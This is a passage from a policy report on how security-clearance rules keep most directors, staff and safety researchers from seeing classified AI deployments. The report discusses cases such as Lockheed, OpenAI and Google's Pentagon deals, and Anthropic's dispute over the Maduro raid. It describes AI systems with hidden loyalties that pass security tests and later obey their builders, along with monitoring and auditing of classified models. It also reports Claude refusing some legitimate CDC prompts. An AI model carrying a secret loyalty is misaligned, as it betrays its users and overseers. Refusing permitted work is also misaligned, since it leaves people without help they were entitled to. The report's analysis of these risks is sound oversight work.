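| Mid-2026 | Total losses to date of about $1.8 billion on that program, and about $1.5 billion on a separate classified missile program |

*Lockheed CEO Accused of Insider Trading in Investor Lawsuit* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports the October 2024 and January 2025 disclosures. Evan Scott became Lockheed's finance chief in April 2025 and began a broad review that led to the July charge.

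On July 22, Lockheed Martin (2025) reported losses of $1.6 billion on three programs. One was classified, and the other two were unclassified helicopter programs for Canada and Turkey, which lost $570 million and $95 million. The classified loss alone reduced earnings by $3.04 per share after tax. Net earnings for the quarter fell to $342 million from $1.6 billion a year earlier. The share price dropped almost 11 percent that day, its steepest fall since October 2021, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lockheed Investor Sues After Classified Program Profit Hit* (2025).

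Lockheed attributed the loss on the classified program to problems with design, integration and testing. It said changes to its processes and testing approach had altered the program's schedule and estimated cost. Chief executive Jim Taiclet called the program a "game-changing capability" but could not tell analysts how many years remained on the fixed-price part of the contract, because that was classified. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed records $1.6B in losses* (2025) quotes the analyst Robert Stallard's complaint that management gave "little assurance that the related risk is now behind us". FlightGlobal noted that Lockheed had revealed little about the aircraft.

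The company's later filings contain more detail. In its report for the quarter ended June 28, Lockheed Martin (2026) listed several causes of the loss, including declining software performance, a new test plan agreed with the customer, and safety-critical design changes. Some of those changes followed "a discrete event", which the company did not describe. Investors also learned that further losses are possible and that Lockheed bears much of the cost of overruns, because the initial phase has a fixed-price contract with an incentive fee.

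Shareholders therefore knew how much the program had lost and roughly why, but not what Lockheed was building or when the risk would end. Uncleared directors would have known at least as much, which was enough to question the decision to accept a fixed price for such difficult work, but only cleared directors could judge whether the engineers were likely to solve the problems.

### The lawsuits over the losses

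An investor filed a proposed class action against Lockheed and several current and former executives on July 28, 2025, in federal court in New York. It covers people who bought the company's securities between January 23, 2024 and July 21, 2025. The plaintiffs allege that Lockheed lacked effective controls for assessing contract risks and overstated its ability to deliver on its contracts, according to *Khan v. Lockheed Martin Corporation* (2025), a page from Labaton Keller Sucharow, the law firm leading the case. The firm represents two Teamsters union pension funds. The plaintiffs amended their complaint in January 2026.

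Shareholders have also filed two derivative suits, in which they sue directors and executives on the company's behalf. They filed them in September 2025 and May 2026 in federal court in Maryland, where Lockheed is incorporated. The claims include breach of duty, gross mismanagement and securities fraud. According to Bloomberg Government, the first suit also alleges that the company gave shareholders misleading information before they voted to re-elect directors in 2024 and 2025. Maryland law governs the directors' duties, so *Caremark* and *Marchand* would not bind the court, although it could find their reasoning persuasive.

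Lockheed's report for the quarter ended June 28, 2026, still listed all three cases as open. The company said it did not expect them to have a material effect on its finances.

Secrecy could make such claims hard to prove. Federal law requires investors who allege securities fraud to describe specific facts suggesting that executives knew the truth, usually before they can demand the company's documents. Plaintiffs often get those facts from former employees. A former engineer on a classified program may be able to describe missed budgets or staff shortages but cannot lawfully disclose that a classified test failed.

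The government can also intervene in a private lawsuit to keep state secrets out of court. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft, secrecy prevented the courts from deciding one of the contractors' main defenses. The Supreme Court left both sides where they had been before the suit. If a court did the same in a shareholder suit, investors who had lost money would probably recover nothing.

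### What this means for an AI developer with public shareholders

Lockheed's investors heard about the aircraft because it lost a lot of money. If the program had earned its expected profit, the company would have had little reason to discuss it. A classified AI contract could be dangerous but profitable, and it could be too small to affect the accounts of a developer with a large commercial business. Investors in a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was on its first day of trading, would hardly notice a $100 million contract, even if the customer used the model to choose military targets.

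Developers also make more public promises about their products than most defense contractors do. Suppose the example company lists its shares and tells investors that no customer uses its models for mass surveillance. A cleared manager knows of a classified program that uses them for this purpose, but the people who wrote the statement have no clearances. The statement would be false, and the company could not correct it by describing the program. It would be safer for a cleared lawyer to check every public claim about military use beforehand, and for the company to drop any claim the lawyer cannot support.

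Shareholders who suspect a problem can ask to inspect some company records, though their rights are weaker than a director's. Recent amendments to Delaware law specify which records they can normally obtain. The Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog explains that if a company lacks certain basic documents, such as minutes of board and committee meetings, the court can order it to produce other records. Unclassified minutes of a committee for classified business might show how often it met and whether it ever asked for access to a program. But shareholders need some evidence of wrongdoing to investigate it, and they will have very little if the secret is well kept.

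Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, Delaware law also allows its shareholders to sue if they believe the directors have failed to balance profit against the company's stated purpose. The plaintiffs in an unlisted company must together own at least 2 percent of the shares, which would cost about $30 billion at Anthropic's first-day value. Once a company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough, so going public gave many more investors the right to sue.

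A shareholder's lawsuit would still be difficult to win. The law protects a director's balancing decision if it was informed and free of conflicts of interest, and if a sensible person could approve it. A shareholder could argue that directors who voted for a classified contract without knowing its purpose were not informed. The directors would reply that they had relied on cleared colleagues. That reply would be much stronger if those colleagues were independent and had reviewed how the customer would use the model as well as the contract's cost.

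An AI developer could let investors check whether such a review is possible. Lockheed publishes its committee's charter and members' names, which reveal nothing about any classified program. A developer could publish the same information, along with how many times the committee met and whether its members received all the access they requested. If a trust or foundation appoints most of the board, as at Anthropic and OpenAI, ordinary shareholders who objected to what was disclosed could not replace the directors, but they could sell their shares or ask the trustees to act.

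## What employees and safety researchers can see

An excluded director can still ask for a contract's cost and unclassified terms, but most employees have no such right, even if their job is to find out whether the company's models are dangerous. They learn about a classified deployment mainly from what managers choose to announce.

### Why most employees stay outside

The NISPOM rule, as published in the eCFR, forbids a reserve of cleared staff, so a company cannot clear its whole safety team in case something goes wrong later. It must first determine that each person's access is essential to a task under a classified contract. Checking a model for dangerous behavior may not count as such a task unless the contract calls for it, so a developer that wants cleared safety researchers may need to write their work into the contract.

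Suppose 120 of the example company's 4,000 employees, or 3 percent, are cleared: the 100 engineers on the defense contract, plus 20 managers, lawyers, security officials and safety researchers. Need-to-know rules further limit what each of them can see. If the agency admits 20 of the engineers to a special access program, only those 20, half a percent of the company's staff, know about it, and they may not discuss it with the other 100 cleared employees.

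The rule makes it easier to restore someone's access than to clear them for the first time. If a researcher's access ended only because the work did, the company can usually restore it without a new investigation, as long as the researcher has stayed with the company and remained eligible, and their last investigation is still current. If the example company gave several safety researchers real tasks on the contract in turn, it could have more people to call on in an emergency.

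### Limited access authorizations

Contractors must make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access. The exception is the limited access authorization, for a person with rare skills that a specific contract urgently needs. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve the request. The authorization cannot cover:

- Top Secret information
- Restricted Data, or Formerly Restricted Data, a related category that mostly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons
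- information that the government has not approved for release to the person's own country
- communications security information
- intelligence information
- NATO information, unless the person is a citizen of a NATO country that has certified their clearance, and the work is for a specific NATO contract
- information that the government has wholly or partly barred from disclosure to foreigners
- information that another government supplied in confidence or as classified.

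That leaves some Secret and Confidential information. The ban on intelligence information may matter most to AI developers. *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* (Martinez, 2026) reports that court documents in Anthropic's case describe government users processing classified documents, summarizing threat assessments and translating intercepted material with Claude.

A Japanese engineer with this authorization might help the example company's model schedule truck repairs, using Secret records that the United States can share with Japan. The engineer could not check the model's summaries of intercepted messages. If one system held both kinds of records, the company would have to separate them or keep the engineer off the system.

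### The foreign-born AI workforce

These limits could affect many of the people who build and test AI models. Roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

That figure includes immigrants who have become US citizens and could include Americans who studied abroad. Both groups can apply for ordinary clearances, so the share of researchers whom the citizenship rule shuts out must be lower than the figure. It covers leading researchers across the country rather than the staff of any one developer, and AI companies do not publish their own numbers.

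According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38 percent of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. This figure also measures education, and some of these researchers may have become American citizens since.

### The argument over vetting foreign staff

Foreign employees can lose access to a model even when nothing about it is classified. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export license to give any foreign person access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

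Unlike the clearance rules, export law treats permanent residents like citizens. A green-card holder could therefore have kept working on the two models but still could not get an ordinary clearance.

Just Security argues for vetting foreign staff more widely instead of barring them. Under its proposal, most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search for their names on government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models, or who test whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would answer questions about their travel, finances and foreign contacts. The few who could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or disable its safeguards would face the strictest checks.

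The argument is partly about competition, since China is the main alternative destination for top researchers and recruits them actively. If American developers became unwilling to hire foreigners, they would push some of those researchers toward their rivals. A June 2026 presidential memorandum offered companies government help vetting personnel, which could make a graded system easier to run.

Security is also an argument against wider access. A researcher who tests a model's knowledge of weapons may receive controlled information in its answers, whatever the purpose of the test. Vetting can fail, especially if the evidence is in a country that will not cooperate or if a foreign government later threatens an employee's family. One person who copied a model's weights could do irreversible damage. American policy is already to deny Chinese nationals licenses for technical data about weapons,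 and Just Security accepts that developers may have to exclude some employees from tests designed to elicit such data.

State law can also make it harder to screen job candidates. In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must tell the candidate and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all.

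Graded vetting is the better policy for unclassified work, because a ban would remove many of the people who understand the models best. Graded vetting would do little for classified deployments, because a company's own checks cannot replace a government clearance, and the exclusions from a limited access authorization apply no matter how carefully the employer has vetted someone. Foreign researchers can contribute most to the safety of a classified system by testing the model before the company delivers it.

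### What safety researchers can check

After delivery, a clearance alone may not be enough to examine the model.

| Task | Researcher without a clearance | Cleared researcher on the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model before delivery | Yes, with unclassified data | Yes |
| Test a version the customer has modified with classified data | No | If the customer gives them access |
| Read the customer's prompts and the model's answers | No | If the system keeps them and the customer gives access |
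| Investigate possible misuse | Only from unclassified facts | Only in programs to which they have access |

#### Reading the logs

A classified system may have no logs to read. German writes that secure systems often delete questions and answers at the end of each session so that nobody can later train a model on them.

Even if the logs survive, need-to-know rules limit who can read them. These systems typically keep secret documents in separate libraries outside the model. An analyst who works on Iraq can search only the Iraq library, and the model writes its answer using documents from that library. A researcher looking for misuse across the whole system might therefore need access to every library, which is more than most analysts have. An agency could reasonably refuse, and the researcher might have to settle for a sample of the logs, or for counts of suspicious requests without their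 content.

#### Testing a modified version

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the cloud providers and the Pentagon test new versions of Claude by giving them prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing their behavior with earlier results and human answers. Anthropic only responds to their feedback and requests. Its uncleared researchers can still study its other models and warn the Pentagon about problems they find.

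According to the court, Anthropic cannot update the deployed copy of Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the government tests before anyone can use it. A flaw that researchers discovered in the public version could therefore remain on a classified network for months.

The problem would be worse if the government trained a model on classified data, which the Pentagon has reportedly discussed. The resulting model could be classified too, because users might extract the secrets from it. Most of the people who built the original model could then not run the new one.

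#### Investigating misuse

Developers are more likely to hear that a model is too cautious than that it is too helpful, because a user who gets forbidden help has no reason to complain. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with its partners and the government to fix it.

A cleared researcher who finds misuse can tell very few people. Before getting access, every cleared employee signs a nondisclosure agreement with the government, usually Standard Form 312, in front of a witness. Anyone who refuses gets no access, and the company must report the refusal. The agreement covers conversations as well as documents, and it binds the signer for life unless the government releases them in writing.

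The researcher can lawfully report classified details to a cleared supervisor who needs to know them, to the responsible inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), or through approved procedures to the congressional committees that oversee the work. If the company's head of safety has no clearance, the researcher cannot explain the problem to them, even though they are best placed to understand it.

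### OpenAI's cleared researchers

OpenAI says it has solved part of this problem. On February 28, 2026, the day after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, OpenAI published an account of its own agreement to supply models for classified systems. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company promised that cleared engineers would help the government use the models, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". (Alignment researchers study how to make models behave as their developers intend.)

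OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud and keep control of its safety software, which includes classifiers (programs that flag suspicious requests or answers). It said this would let it "independently verify" that nobody used its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions about people. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

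After criticism, OpenAI announced new wording on March 2 that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a new agreement.

On paper, OpenAI's staff can see much more than Anthropic's could, since Anthropic had no access even to the risk scores that Claude's safeguard recorded. But "in the loop" could mean anything from reading every flagged prompt to attending a monthly meeting. OpenAI's statement does not specify how many researchers are cleared, or whether they can read prompts or stop a use they consider forbidden. OpenAI could disclose most of this without revealing anything about a military operation.

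The right to end the contract also depends on these researchers. If they found a violation, they could give the details only to executives and directors with the required access, and everyone else at OpenAI would have to take their word for it.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract seemed to offer a real guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance. But OpenAI had published only part of the contract, and Bullock warned that other terms could weaken the guarantee, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Chief executive Sam Altman later apologized for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and at least one senior employee resigned over it.

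### The Google employees' letter

On April 27, 2026, more than 560 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. Otherwise, they wrote, harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). According to The Next Web, the signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents (directors at Google are managers, not board members).

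Google went ahead, and Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, replied in a memo to staff that "staying engaged with governments, including on national security," would help democracies benefit from responsible technology, according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026). The company also told employees that it "proudly" works with the US military.

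The agreement allows any lawful use. It states that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Bullock read the agreement as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful government use. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, wrote that Google "affirms it can't veto usage".

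The employees were right that classified work would prevent most of them from seeing how the military used their models. Refusing all such work was the only way to guarantee that they would not contribute to uses they could not see. Safety researchers with clearances could reduce the problem, but a thousand worried colleagues would still depend on a few people who could not tell them what they had found.

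Google's managers, however, were responsible for some of the secrecy, not the clearance rules. An unnamed DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many employees did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it, and that the memo did not explicitly acknowledge it. No security rule prevents a company from telling its staff about an unclassified agreement. Google could have told them the main terms and how many safety researchers it planned to have cleared.

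In 2018, employee pressure led Google not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which analyzed drone footage with AI. Thousands of employees had signed a petition against it, and several had resigned. A former employee who left over Maven said Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which makes protests harder to organize. Layoffs have also weakened employees' bargaining power.

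Employees can still act on unclassified facts. In March 2026, a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its appeal against the Pentagon. They did not need clearances because the government order they were arguing about had been published. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the brief among the case's documents.

### The dispute over Claude in Venezuela

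On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir, although it was unclear how. The Journal's sources said that after the raid, an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir about Claude's use (SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*).

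The government presented the question as a threat. A senior official said Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, "indicating that they might not approve if it was". A Pentagon official told Fox News that the question alarmed the Palantir executive, who reported it to the department.

Anthropic denied this account. In Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the department, or with partners such as Palantir "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that when Hegseth raised the matter at a meeting on February 24, chief executive Dario Amodei again denied that the company had expressed concerns to Palantir.

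Two courts later examined the episode. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government's record did not show whether the Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's ability to do the task, its legality or morality, or something else. The government identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use. Both sides accepted that Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection before the department acted against the company.

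The federal appeals court in Washington took the department's worries more seriously. According to Martinez, the court described an Anthropic executive raising concerns about Claude's use in an unnamed "sensitive overseas military operation". The majority concluded that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

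None of this establishes what anyone at Anthropic knew about Claude's role. The company said it could not comment on whether the military had used Claude in any particular operation, which it could have said whether or not it knew. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, so if an executive did ask Palantir, that may have been the only way to find out.

In the March memo that justified labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company's "hostile posture" had worsened because its leaders questioned the use of their technology during active military operations. Employees at other developers could reasonably conclude that their company might lose its government business if they ask a partner how the military uses their model.

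A developer could reduce that danger by agreeing on a procedure before signing a contract. The contract could name the cleared employees who may ask about a use, the official who must answer, and the uses the customer must report without being asked. The Pentagon might not accept such terms. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's bans. Those calls would have given a few cleared employees some knowledge of the most sensitive uses. Michael described the proposal as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

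## Whether these walls help executives and officials act unchecked

Clearance investigators look for signs that a person might leak secrets or give in to blackmail. They do not try to predict whether a chief executive and a defense official might agree to use a classified AI system for something the company's board, or the law, would forbid. Some researchers think advanced AI will make such agreements much more dangerous, and the clearance rules could make them easier to hide.

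### Research on AI and concentrated power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from the fact that anyone who wants to seize a government has always needed help. Soldiers, officials and technicians have to go along with the plan, and they can refuse or talk. AI systems that could do those people's jobs would remove that obstacle. The paper describes three ways this could happen:

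- Political or military leaders replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The leaders of an AI project build in a secret loyalty, so that the system passes security tests and later obeys them instead of its official users.
- A few senior people in a company or government keep the most capable systems to themselves, and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

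Secrecy helps most with hidden loyalties and exclusive access, because both depend on potential objectors not finding out. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several separate parties, and governments to buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) worry about ordinary commercial secrecy. AI companies use their newest models internally before the public hears of them, so a small group could use those models to gain power without outsiders noticing.

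The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, is more concerned that the US government will capture the companies. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, developers can volunteer to show the government certain models before anyone else, but the threshold for which models are included is classified. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that "a narrow few" are deciding who may use these models, on terms the public cannot see. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask President Trump to publish the framework behind the order.

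The argument in these works extends easily to facility clearances, though none of them is mainly about clearances. Only a few people at a company know what a classified program does, and the chief executive and the customer's officials largely decide who they are. Everyone else, including most directors, may have the power to stop the work but lack the facts that would lead them to use it. An executive and an official who wanted to misuse a model would therefore have fewer people to persuade or deceive than in an ordinary business.

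### How many people would have to keep quiet

If a defense agency admitted the example company's chief executive and 20 engineers to a special access program, 21 of its 4,000 employees would know about the work. The chief executive would be the only one of its nine directors who knew.

More people on the government's side would know. The agency's analysts would use the model, and its lawyers and inspector general might review it. A cloud provider's cleared staff might run the servers. Federal law also requires the Defense Department to report its special access programs to Congress's defense committees every year. The defense secretary can waive the normal report for an especially sensitive program, but must still inform the committees' chairs and senior minority members.

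Many of these people could work on a system without recognizing that it was being misused. Suppose an official wanted to track opposition politicians. Each analyst might run a few searches that looked routine, and only someone who saw them together would notice that they targeted the opposition. Need-to-know rules let very few people see all the searches together.

The 20 engineers would be harder to deceive, because they build and maintain the system. But if two of them supervised AI agents that did the work of the other 18, the company would have three witnesses, including the chief executive. It could not clear the other 18 just to have more people watching, because the rules ban a reserve of cleared staff. Automation and the clearance rules could together shrink the group, which is the best reason to take the argument more seriously for AI developers than for shipyards.

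### Who chooses the insiders

The board votes on which directors to exclude, and DCSA has to agree, so a chief executive cannot pick a friendly group of insiders alone. The board can also increase the number of cleared directors who are not executives, because DCSA requires the chair to hold a clearance. If the example company's board replaced the president as chair with one of the three excluded American directors, that director would have to seek a clearance. Once that director was cleared, the company would have three cleared non-executive directors instead of two.

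The board has much less influence over individual programs. If the chief executive does not nominate an independent director for access to a program, and the official in charge does not ask for one, no independent director will know about it. This can happen without the two of them planning it, so an outsider could not tell whether they had conspired or were only being cautious.

The surveillance program that President George W. Bush authorized after the September 11, 2001 attacks shows how much the choice of insiders can matter. The National Security Agency (NSA) collected communications without the usual court warrants, and the White House tightly controlled who could know. The Justice Department relied on one lawyer, John Yoo, for the initial legal assessment. Its inspector general called this reliance "extraordinary and inappropriate" in the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance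 Program* (2009), a joint review by five agencies' inspectors general.

Other Justice Department lawyers who later gained access found serious flaws in Yoo's analysis. In March 2004 senior officials there refused to certify the program as lawful, several prepared to resign, and Bush changed parts of it. Limiting access had helped delay an effective objection for more than two years. A handful of new insiders then forced a change, which suggests that a company could also gain a lot by giving access to one or two more independent people.

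### Power without facts

Excluded directors can act without evidence that would hold up in court. A board can usually dismiss a chief executive without giving a reason, and it can turn down a contract because the terms are too broad. The clearance rules therefore do little to stop a board from refusing dangerous work at the start.

The walls matter more if the misuse begins later. Directors who have heard nothing unusual have no reason to intervene, and few boards would remove a successful chief executive on a hunch. If a director asks, the chief executive can truthfully answer that the matter is classified, whether or not there is anything to hide.

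A board could adopt a policy that the company will not join any program unless the customer gives at least one independent director access to it. Directors without access could then enforce the policy by asking the chief executive whether the company has complied, which requires only a yes or no. This would fail for a program whose existence is classified, because even an honest chief executive who had broken the policy could not lawfully tell an uncleared director.

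### Is foreign access the greater danger?

The clearance rules exist because foreign governments steal military technology, as the intrusions at QinetiQ showed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI companies protected their most important secrets so poorly that China could easily take them. He wanted the core research moved into highly secure facilities with heavy government involvement. He also expected the courts, Congress and the military's traditions to restrain a government project better than anything restrains a private chief executive.

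Foreign theft is the better-documented danger. Nobody has shown that an American company and an official used a classified AI system to seize power. A company that opened its classified work to all its staff would also give spies many more targets, and a thief only needs to copy a model's weights once.

But a company can add checks without opening the work to everyone. The example company has 120 cleared employees and two cleared independent directors, so clearing two more American directors would enlarge the cleared group by less than 2 percent, and neither would need access to the model's weights. The extra risk of espionage would be small compared with the benefit of having someone other than the chief executive's subordinates look at the program. The constitutional checks Aschenbrenner trusts also depend on information, since a court or committee cannot restrain a program it does not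 know about.

### Outside directors and cleared staff

Companies with foreign owners may already have some protection, because their outside directors and proxy holders must have no previous ties to the company and so would have little personal reason to protect a dishonest chief executive. But the rules do not require the same distance from the government, and Verstein found that many outside directors had worked for the agency that approves them. These outsiders are better placed to catch an executive cheating the government than one acting together with it. A developer with no significant foreign investors would not have them.

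Cleared employees can also object. A 2009 executive order forbids classifying information to conceal violations of the law. Federal law protects contractors' staff from reprisals for reporting violations through approved channels, and Congress extended protection to intelligence contractors' employees in 2018. An agency could still suspend the clearance of an employee who complained, and courts would probably not examine whether the suspension was justified.

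Telephone companies faced this choice after September 11. Qwest's chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, refused a government request for customers' call records after learning that it came without a warrant or other legal process, his lawyer said. Other companies helped the NSA. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, publicly described a locked room in San Francisco where he said equipment copied internet traffic for the agency. Klein was not part of the secret program and inferred this from wiring and documents. In 2008 Congress gave the companies that had helped immunity from lawsuits.

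Both an executive and an uncleared technician could therefore resist or expose secret work. An AI developer's staff might find it harder to do what Klein did, because they have no cable to trace when a model runs in a government data center.

### Whether the defense industry's record applies to AI

Defense contractors have kept secrets from most of their directors and employees for decades. There is no publicly known case of American contractors and officials using a classified program to take over the government, and thousands of companies seem to do classified work without serious abuse. Some abuses could have gone undetected, though a successful takeover would be hard to miss.

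Secrecy has helped people steal money. Representative Randy Cunningham, who sat on the House intelligence committee, pleaded guilty in 2005 to conspiring to take at least $2.4 million in bribes, mainly from defense contractors. In 2008 Kyle Foggo, formerly the CIA's third-ranking official, pleaded guilty to fraud after steering contracts to a friend. Investigators caught both men, so the checks worked eventually, but the cases show that a few insiders and officials can collude even when all have passed the government's vetting.

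The record is less reassuring for general-purpose AI. A contractor would need new equipment and many engineers to secretly turn a transport aircraft into a surveillance system, but an agency might change what a language model does by giving it different instructions and documents. The company might not have to do any new work, so its engineers would have no occasion to object. Telephone companies are a closer precedent than aircraft makers because they served the public and the NSA over the same network.

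AI developers may likewise use the same weights for commercial and classified versions of a model. Researchers without clearances can then search the shared weights for a secret loyalty before the company delivers them, and millions of commercial users may expose other flaws. But their findings would not cover changes the customer made later, such as training on classified data, different instructions or weaker safeguards.

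Shared weights also mean that anyone who planted a secret loyalty in the original model would plant it in both versions. They could then influence the classified system without going through the clearance process. To prevent this, the company needs strong controls over commercial training more than additional cleared directors.

Staff who work on both classified and commercial projects create a different problem. Engineers who learn on a classified contract how to make a model better at hacking cannot reveal the classified details, but they may use the general skills in their commercial work. Their uncleared managers could then approve a more dangerous model without understanding where the improvement came from.

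### Safeguards a company could adopt

A developer can do several things to make secret cooperation harder without asking Congress or DCSA to change the rules.

| Safeguard | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared committee with an independent majority | Directors must undergo investigation, and fewer people can serve | Managers do not mention a program, or the agency refuses access |
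| Contract right to brief named directors | The company gives up something else in negotiations | The agency moves sensitive work to another contract |
| Cleared trustee | The government gains some influence over the trust | The trustee cannot explain a concern to the others |
| Published unclassified terms of use | Competitors and critics can see what the company conceded | Outsiders cannot tell whether the customer follows the terms |
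| Disclosure of how many directors are excluded | Investors may lose confidence in the board | A director counted as cleared may know nothing about a program |
| Cleared outside auditors | Few firms are likely to have both the clearances and the expertise | The company pays them, and the customer controls their access |

The contract right should come first, because several of the other safeguards depend on it. If the contract makes supervision by two named independent directors part of the work, those directors can more easily show a need-to-know. The clause should also cover their replacements and any later change in how the customer uses the model.

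This clause would not restrict the customer, so the Pentagon could accept it and still insist on "any lawful use". It might refuse anyway, given how it reacted when an Anthropic executive reportedly asked about the Maduro raid. RUSI points out that without common standards, each developer has to negotiate with the government alone. The Pentagon would find the clause harder to reject if several developers asked for it.

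The example company could form a committee by clearing one more independent director. If the chief executive also joined, the three independent directors would still have a majority, although Lockheed's rule against executive members is safer. The committee's chair could ask the agency directly each year for a list of the company's classified work. The agency might leave out programs the chair had no access to, but the chief executive, acting alone, could no longer conceal a program from the committee.

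A cleared trustee would be most useful with a power they could use without explaining why. For example, a trust's rules could let that trustee require the board to propose another independent director for a clearance. The new director could then check whether the trustee's concern was justified, and the other trustees would not have to judge an accusation they could not hear. The trust should avoid choosing someone whose career depends on the agency.

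Publishing the terms of use works best if the company includes all the unclassified terms, including amendments. OpenAI published only part of its terms. With the full text, a director excluded from the work could at least ask an independent lawyer what the customer was allowed to do.

The example company could also disclose that it excludes five of its nine directors from classified work, and that two of the other four are executives. This would reveal nothing about the contract. The company should check with DCSA that the wording would not count as promoting its clearance. Investors would learn more if the company disclosed whether an independent director has access to every program, but the government might classify that information.

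An audit firm that examined classified systems would need its own facility clearance. The developer could sponsor the firm as a subcontractor if the audit were part of the classified contract. The auditors could then compare a sample of prompts and answers with the company's policy, as far as the customer allowed. They should report to the cleared committee, since a chief executive involved in the misuse could otherwise suppress their findings.

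### The auditors under the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) promised to hire outside auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI) on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all their reports.

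The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that they set no date for the auditors to finish.

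The controls are supposed to cover models "during training and deployment", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Running a model on a classified network is deployment, so an auditor could argue that the accord covers it. But the published commitments do not mention classified work or clearances, and a voluntary agreement cannot override the NISPOM rule. Unless a company and its customer make separate arrangements, the auditors will probably see the original model and its commercial uses but not what happens on classified networks.

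The deadline makes those arrangements unlikely at first. The companies had four weeks from the December announcement to hire an auditor. Even under DCSA's faster process for start-ups, a firm without a facility clearance would probably need months to get one. A company could hire a firm that already had a clearance, but that firm would still need the customer's permission to examine a particular program.

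Some developers also have little for an auditor to inspect. Anthropic could not have shown an auditor the Pentagon's prompts because it had no access to them. The safety software that OpenAI says it controls could provide records for a cleared auditor to check.

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the criticism is sound. A developer could agree with its auditor to exclude classified systems from the audit, then publish a favorable report that readers mistake for a judgment on all its work. Each report should state whether it covers classified deployments.

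Two senior officials have the authority to help the auditors get access. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that oversees the accord, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon is a vice chair. Clayton's office controls access to compartmented intelligence, and Michael's department buys AI for classified use. But the auditors would then depend on the customers whose conduct they might need to question.

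Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Reflection have not signed the accord, although they were among the seven companies that had agreed by May to let the Pentagon use their models on classified systems.

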